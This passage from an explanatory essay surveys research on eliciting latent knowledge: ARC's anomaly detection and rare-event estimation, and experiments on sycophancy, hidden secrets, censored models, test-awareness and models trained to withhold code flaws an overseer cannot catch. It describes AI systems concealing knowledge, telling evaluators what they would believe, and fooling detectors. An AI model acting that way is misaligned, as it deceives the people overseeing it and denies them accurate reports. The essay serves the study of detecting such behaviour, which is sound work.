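New defences are a more serious problem. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault during training, and the AI later stops a thief with a clever trick. The diamond still appears on the screen, but because of a trick that is as unfamiliar as tampering, so the detector may reject the kind of plan the owners bought the AI to produce.

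ARC's suggested remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally the two readings agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. That is still why they agree when a clever defence keeps the diamond in place, but when a thief tampers with both sensors, they agree because of the tampering. The detector would flag the plan if it found an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement.

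This works only if the diamond is the last thing the two readings have in common. If the camera and the plate both store their data in one recorder, the recorder's contents explain their agreement on ordinary nights as well as the diamond does. A memory fault that replays an old hour of data makes the readings agree through those contents, much as a clever defence makes them agree through the diamond, so the detector could accept the fault. The owners would need sensors that stay independent all the way to the predictor's forecast, the same requirement that made extra cameras an incomplete answer.

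The approach also depends on a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have, and on a way to find explanations. Christiano thought there was a good chance that nobody could find them. He proposed testing detectors on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that a developer plants in a network to change its behaviour, because testers would then know which mechanism was at work. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors on the internal features of language models. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. These detectors did not use the kind of explanations ARC wants, so the result is only indirect evidence about its plan.

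### From reasons to rare events

ARC's search for a definition led it to mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, its 2022 paper, studies reasoning that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the paper, presented this work in an interview with Filan (2023) as a step towards a mathematical definition of an anomaly.

By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose developers have a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and want to know how often an AI produces them. Running the AI on random inputs and counting takes far too long if catastrophes are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and counting would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew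 this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

Averaging a network's output over n random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by n. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation of its structure, at most about as long as the network itself, that lets an estimator match this accuracy on average in about the same computing time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it cannot rely on unexamined inputs behaving like the ones it has examined.

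For example, suppose a network takes 30-bit inputs, and the available explanation suggests an average output of 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. The mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for the 100 inputs tested, which gives an average of 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million. It extends the pattern to other inputs only if there is an explanation for it. This requirement is meant to protect against an AI that behaves well whenever anyone checks.

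People would not have to understand the explanation, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would build it up as the network is trained. ARC would accept doubling the cost of training to do this, which is a looser standard than it had in 2021.

Evidence for the principle comes mainly from simple cases, such as networks with random parameters. *Low probability estimation* describes experiments on small language models of one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internal structure beat plain sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that did not use it. Jacob Hilton's team at ARC then turned to theory on simpler networks.

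Estimating how often a detector will report a catastrophe doesn't help if the AI can fool the detector, as it can in the problem of the vault. *Competing with sampling* leaves that problem to anomaly detection, which it sketches in a footnote. The AI would learn to avoid outputs that look catastrophic and outputs that look safe for an unusual reason.

Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave his own view of the agenda in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He lists anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC's description of its current work still presents formal explanations of networks as the most promising approach to the agenda in the 2021 report. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director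 plans to spend six months trying to find such explanations and use them to detect and correct misalignment.

Winer also describes how the newer methods could handle scientific facts that an AI knows and people do not. Extracting all such facts from a trained network may be impossible, for the same cryptographic reason that makes an obfuscated simulator hard to recognise. ARC would instead add each fact to the explanation during training, as the network learns it. The estimated risk of catastrophe would then include harmful plans that rely on those facts.

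In the case of the memory fault, the estimator would then learn about the rhythm of the motors when the predictor did. It would still need a definition of the catastrophe it was estimating. If the definition were "the camera shows an empty pedestal", the estimator could understand the fault perfectly and still conclude that the plan was safe. Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to, and notes that anomaly detection would be valuable for this because it might distinguish a world that looks good from one in which someone has hacked the cameras.

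## What have experiments with language models shown?

To score whether a model reports what it knows, an experimenter needs the right answers. Nobody has these for facts that people don't know, so researchers usually choose questions they can answer and use the true answers only for scoring. For training, they use labels from a weaker model or a few annotators, or no labels at all. Friedl and colleagues draw two versions of a diagram in which an engineer evaluates code. In the first she sees directly whether the code is correct, and in the second she has to guess. An experiment on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) needs the second version during training and the first for scoring afterwards.

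### Weak teachers

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weak one, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. The weak model, standing in for people, labelled a set of questions and made some mistakes. The researchers then fine-tuned the already trained strong model on those labels, meaning they trained it further. In one case GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. The strong models became more accurate than their teachers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds that they avoided some of the teachers' errors but not all. The strong models did better when the researchers first trained them on unlabelled material related to the task, which may have made the relevant concept more prominent.

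This result is some of the best evidence that models may naturally learn to be honest. Imitating the teacher perfectly would have fitted the labels best, but training produced answers closer to the truth. The result depends, however, on how easily the student can predict the teacher's mistakes. Little in GPT-4's earlier training would have rewarded predicting GPT-2's mistakes, but that training included an enormous amount of text by people, from which it could learn the mistakes people make. Human errors might therefore be easier to copy than a weak model's.

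*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), from Redwood Research, tests a situation closer to the vault example. It uses four text datasets in which each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements indicate success, the task is to tell whether the success is real or something tampered with the measurements. The researchers built the datasets themselves, so they knew which successes were false. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible scores.

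*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (ECT) also proposes a method in which developers state in every training example how good the evaluator is. During training, they describe flawed evaluators honestly. At deployment, they describe a flawless evaluator and hope that the model answers accordingly.

In one experiment, a small language model had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the sum was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing with the user. The number s, between 0.5 and 1.5, represented how suggestible the evaluator was. If all values of s are equally common, a model that always agrees with the user earns the same average reward as an honest one. A model that can read s in its prompt can earn more by being honest when s is below 1 and agreeing when s is above 1. After training, the researchers set the value of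 s in the prompt to zero, lower than any value the model had seen.

On average, the model trained with the labels accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. The labelled model's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. It learned to use the label in six of nine training runs, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as it had been at the start.

Honesty already earned more reward in half of the training range, so the method did not have to discover it from bad feedback alone. A label of zero, which describes an evaluator who misses nothing, extends that half. In the vault, every human evaluator in the training data would miss the memory fault, however careful she was labelled. A reporter could take the zero label to mean the best person imaginable, and would then answer as the best-effort human simulator does.

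The other experiment concerned political slant. The researchers trained a model on articles by simulated progressive and conservative writers, with each article labelled by its writer's politics, and then asked the model for unbiased writing. Its answers to paired questions from opposite sides were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the labels were left out and 82.0% before any of this training. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the decline. An AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles graded the answers, and the researchers treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction, not its size.

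### Answers that hang together

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and three other researchers introduced in 2022, uses no labels. As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. CCS turns a question into two statements, such as "Is the diamond in the room? Yes" and "Is the diamond in the room? No", and records the activations for each. It then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that can serve as a probability of truth, p⁺ for the first statement and p⁻ for the second. The loss for each pair is

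(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This formula does not refer to truth. The answer to "Would a person accept this statement?" also flips between a claim and its denial, so a human simulator can have as low a loss as a direct translator. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this problem arises in practice when they found that CCS could learn to detect whether a statement agreed with a character in the prompt.

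Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one at a time, favouring changes that raise the score

α × (sum of log P(label | all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

The model itself supplies the probabilities, and α sets their weight. The first part is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, which suggests that they all follow one concept. The second part rules out labels that cannot all be right, such as "correct" for two different answers to the same sum. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels the search found.

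| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

Crowd workers provided the reference labels in the last row, and ICM outperformed them. Wen and colleagues write that they were very sceptical of such good results. They reran the method on a file with the labels removed, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code.

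They also had the model guess which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task at which language models are far better than people. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80%, both with ICM and with training on the genders the bloggers had stated. This test is closer to narrow elicitation than most of the others, because everyone understands the question but the annotators evidently missed many of the clues to the answer.

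ICM fails when the concept people want is not prominent in the model. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, as they had expected.

A language model surely has the concept of a diamond being in a room, but in the vault that concept has a rival, which is what people would believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ICM labels 100 nights with a diamond on the screen, and that on five of them the memory fault has hidden a theft. If the labels follow what people would believe, all 100 are "safe", and the model might give each label a probability of 99%. If the labels follow the truth, the model might give 99% to each label for the ordinary nights but only 90% to each of the other five. The natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to about −1.0 for the labels that follow belief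 and −1.5 for those that follow the truth, so the search selects the first set. The reverse could happen with a model in which the truth is the stronger concept. Nobody can tell from the coherence of the labels which kind of model they have.

### Three conditions that real tasks are likely to have

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rival concept displaces the intended one. They compared CCS with several other methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) trained on easy examples.

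One test used mathematical problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and had a character in the prompt agree with one of the two at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Superfluous punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two, perhaps because these features are less prominent to the model. Another test used statements from a fact-checking website, each with a political leaning and a verdict on its accuracy. Even when the prompt specified accuracy, the results of nearly every method matched the political leaning more closely than the verdict.

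The second condition was that bad cases are rare. The examples were sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method rates a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one; guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, almost every method scored 0.75 or less. The exception was a probe trained on unrelated data, labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 in one with 8 billion.

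The 0.87 is encouraging, because labels about numbers contain no human mistakes about malicious commands. It suggests that the larger model represents "this claim is false" in much the same way for arithmetic and for computer security. If the SmartVault's predictor also represented false claims about the diamond in that way, labels on easy questions might be enough. But competent programmers can recognise malicious commands too, so the test does not show whether the probe had found the truth or only what a well-informed person would say.

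For the third condition, the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores for the mathematics and noncommittal scores for the politics. On the researchers' measure, 50% means that the scores vary as much for the politics as for the mathematics, and no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. Such a reporter would give a firm answer even when asked whether the strawberry assembled from atoms is really a strawberry.

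Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining several methods would help, but this helped only sometimes. Some of their tests are artificial, and they did not try fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Their main warning is that the tasks for which people most want such methods have no true labels, so a method can fail without anyone noticing until the consequences appear.

### Asking the activations

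A probe can recover an answer that the model does not give. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained where the models answered truthfully could usually read the right answer from the activations when the output was false. Later researchers use such models to test methods. *MechELK* (2026), for instance, scores its method by how often it recovers the known answer. However, the researchers planted the cue that makes a quirky model answer falsely, and they have a correct label for every question.

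An activation oracle goes further than a probe by answering questions about activations in words, so it is a working counterpart of the reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They inserted activations from the original into the copy as it read a question. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three types: questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a statement is true), and exercises in predicting the words just before or after a stretch of activations.

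The main test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of them each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. The corresponding figures for hidden instructions, which a model followed without mentioning them, were 59% and 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret in the study, letting the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is..." worked better than the oracle, even though this method uses no activations.

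Researchers studying these oracles have found a version of the human simulator problem, which they call text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer as anyone who had read it would. Such an oracle scores well whenever the text contains the answer, but its answers give users nothing they could not have found by reading the text. Tests with secret words avoid this problem because the words are not in the prompt.

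In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used a model that had learned the tastes and origins of 100 invented people. The oracle was given activations from a prompt containing only a name and had to state a fact such as that person's favourite food. For the open models it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy without the training. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The open models themselves could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracle missed most of what they had learned. It also tends to guess, because its training does not teach it to express doubt.

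In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the guessing and the text inversion. They gave a second language model a passage of the examined model's reasoning and told it to split the passage in two and write a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from the examined model's activations on that part. This and other changes raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores zero, but the oracles still often invent things.

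One remedy is to ask repeatedly. On the secret-word task, the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The researchers then kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed. These made up 19.4% of all cases, and the oracle was right on 94.3% of them. This filter removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but it does not catch a reporter that consistently says what people would believe.

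### Does a decoder inherit the limits of its labels?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can train decoders like these oracles only on cases where they can find out what the activations contain. In other cases, the researchers depend on the decoder generalising correctly, just as the builder does after labelling the easy nights in the vault.

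How much an oracle inherits human mistakes depends on the kind of training example. An oracle trained on "Is this statement true?" learns from somebody's verdict and can pick up the mistakes in it. One trained to predict neighbouring words learns from the actual text, so nobody has to judge the facts. But that text contains only what a person or a model has written down. If a predictor computes how the motors affect the camera's memory but never puts it into words, no training example will contain it.

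Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the activation itself as the target. The two parts of their natural language autoencoder both start as copies of the model under study.

1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original.

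The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (variance of the original activations),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Trained autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. In principle this escapes the human labels, because a description that conveys an unlabelled fact makes the reconstruction better.

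In practice, the method still relies on human material at the start. The verbaliser initially produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to reproduce another language model's summaries of the text. This alone was enough to explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. A penalty then keeps later descriptions readable, and presumably also discourages the verbaliser from inventing vocabulary for anything the summaries had no words for. The reward also depends on how much of the activation a fact accounts for, which may have little to do with the fact's importance. If the memory fault accounted for a thousandth of the variance in the predictor's activations, leaving it out would reduce the variance explained by at most 0.001, and the autoencoders already leave 0.2 to 0.4 unexplained.

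The two parts might instead develop a code in which ordinary phrases carry information that no reader could see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the researchers found little sign of a code.

The descriptions contain many false claims. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more reliable than isolated ones. A theme could be enough in the vault case, because a description that repeatedly mentioned old data would be a reason to reject the plan, even if it got every detail of the fault wrong.

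In another case from the study, the researchers did not know the answer beforehand. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

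They could not confirm their other main finding in this way. According to the descriptions, Opus 4.6 often believes it is being tested without saying so, but nobody can directly observe whether it does. They therefore changed conditions that should affect this belief. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions became rarer when they made a test more realistic, and were rare in ordinary use. Only two of 50 real programming sessions showed any, and both were about designing tests.

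This is good evidence, with one weakness. A more artificial scenario also looks more like a test to any reader, so a verbaliser that reconstructed the text and described how it would strike a reader would show the same pattern. The researchers' third manipulation is harder to explain this way, because it acts on the model's activations directly. The same is true of an experiment in which the prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the difference between the two versions into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The description had evidently captured something the model was using to choose its answer, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief.

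### Models that hold something back

In most of these tests the researchers planted the secret, but *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examined concealment that was already there. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, often states falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but it occasionally answers correctly, so it must have the knowledge. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to generate 960 questions and took 90 test questions from those that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately. They also used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts that good answers should contain, and checked its claims with another model.

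The smaller of two Qwen3 models brought up 26% of these facts over ten attempts at each question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics, it brought up 73%. The extra facts must have come from the model, since the examples did not contain them. Filling the prompt with earlier questions and answers also worked well, as did presenting the question as part of a document for the model to continue.

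Detecting the falsehoods was even easier. When the researchers showed a censored model its own reply as though another model had written it, it judged whether the reply was false almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. But when they asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

Training the model against the truth had not removed its knowledge, and methods that used no labels on the censored subjects recovered much of it. But some of these methods seem to have worked by disrupting the censorship, since even ordinary chat examples helped. The researchers had also chosen questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully. A human simulator would not lapse in this way, because it is not suppressing a different answer.

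In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues made the concealment depend on what the overseer can check. Their models look for security flaws in computer code. A small model acts as the overseer, in place of a person or a weaker trusted AI. On the test examples, it finds about 91% of the easy flaws, such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data, but only 8% of the hard ones, such as using memory after releasing it. The stronger model finds 98% of the easy flaws and 71% of the hard ones.

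The researchers trained the stronger model to report the easy flaws and keep quiet about the hard ones. They then trained it further to resist repeated questioning and attempts to retrain it. They argue that a useful test model has to meet three conditions:

- It withholds only what the overseer would miss.
- It goes on withholding when people try to get the answer out.
- It still has the knowledge, as shown by its written reasoning, which the overseer does not see.

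A method that succeeds against a model with weak defences may fail against one with stronger defences, and no method can find knowledge that the model has lost. The researchers judge that their best model withstands questioning but only partly withstands further training.

The model's answers follow the pattern that Christiano and colleagues feared, so researchers can use the experiment to test whether a method breaks that pattern. The experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces the pattern, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to follow it.

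### How close do these tests come to the memory fault?

The studies differ most in who lacked the answer and in how the researchers could check it.

| Study | Hidden answer | Who lacked it | How the researchers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Answers to standard tasks | A weaker model | Existing answer keys |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | Whether a sum is right | Nobody; the reward was faulty | Arithmetic |
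| Wen and colleagues, blog posts | The writer's gender | Most annotators, much of the time | The writers' own statements |
| Canavan and colleagues | Whether commands are malicious | Nobody; most methods had no labels | Existing labels |
| Karvonen and colleagues | A secret word | Anyone who read only the prompt | Other researchers had planted it |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Censored facts | Users of the censored model | Facts from an uncensored model |
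| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Why a model replied in Russian | Everyone, at first | They found the training data |
| Finke and colleagues | A flaw in code | A weaker model | Databases of known flaws |

Every one of these answers fits into ordinary words. That is less of a drawback than it may seem, because "the diamond is gone" does too. What sets the memory fault apart is its cause, which no human science contains. The hard flaws in Finke and colleagues' study belong to categories that programmers have named and catalogued. In the Russian case nobody knew the cause at first, but everyone understood it on seeing the data. On the scale of unknown facts that runs from the evolved radio to the memory fault, these examples belong in the top two rows. The blog posts are harder to place, since nobody has listed what the model noticed in them, but it may be nothing that a linguist would find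 strange. (The concepts from AlphaZero had no ready names, but that study tested whether people could learn them, not whether a system would report them.)

An experiment could come much closer, because researchers can know what happened without knowing why. They could train a predictor on records from a new type of memory chip, including the commands each chip received and what it later contained. The reporter would have to say whether the stored data had changed without any instruction to change it. Researchers could check the answer by reading out the chip, even if no physicist could explain the change.

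For the experiment to work, the people who label the training examples must not see the readout, or they would not be fooled. The predictor must forecast changes that the best human model of the chip misses, since otherwise there is no hidden knowledge to elicit. The researchers would also need a second reporter that sees only the commands and the displayed output. If the two reporters do equally well, the one that reads the predictor's state may only be doing text inversion. Some of the test cases should come from a search for plans that look good, because a random sample could easily miss the dangerous ones.

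Such a test would need many cases. If a reporter makes no mistakes in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Excluding an error rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 error-free readouts. Even then, the bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way, and a new search could produce different kinds of plans.

Of the studies since mid-2026, Finke and colleagues' comes closest to this problem in one respect, because the model knows more than the overseer and whether it stays silent depends on that gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, from two months before mid-2026, comes closer in another respect, because the researchers did not know what they would find. Neither study has a hidden cause that people lack the concepts to describe, or a reporter that learned to mislead simply because its training contained only cases people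 could judge.
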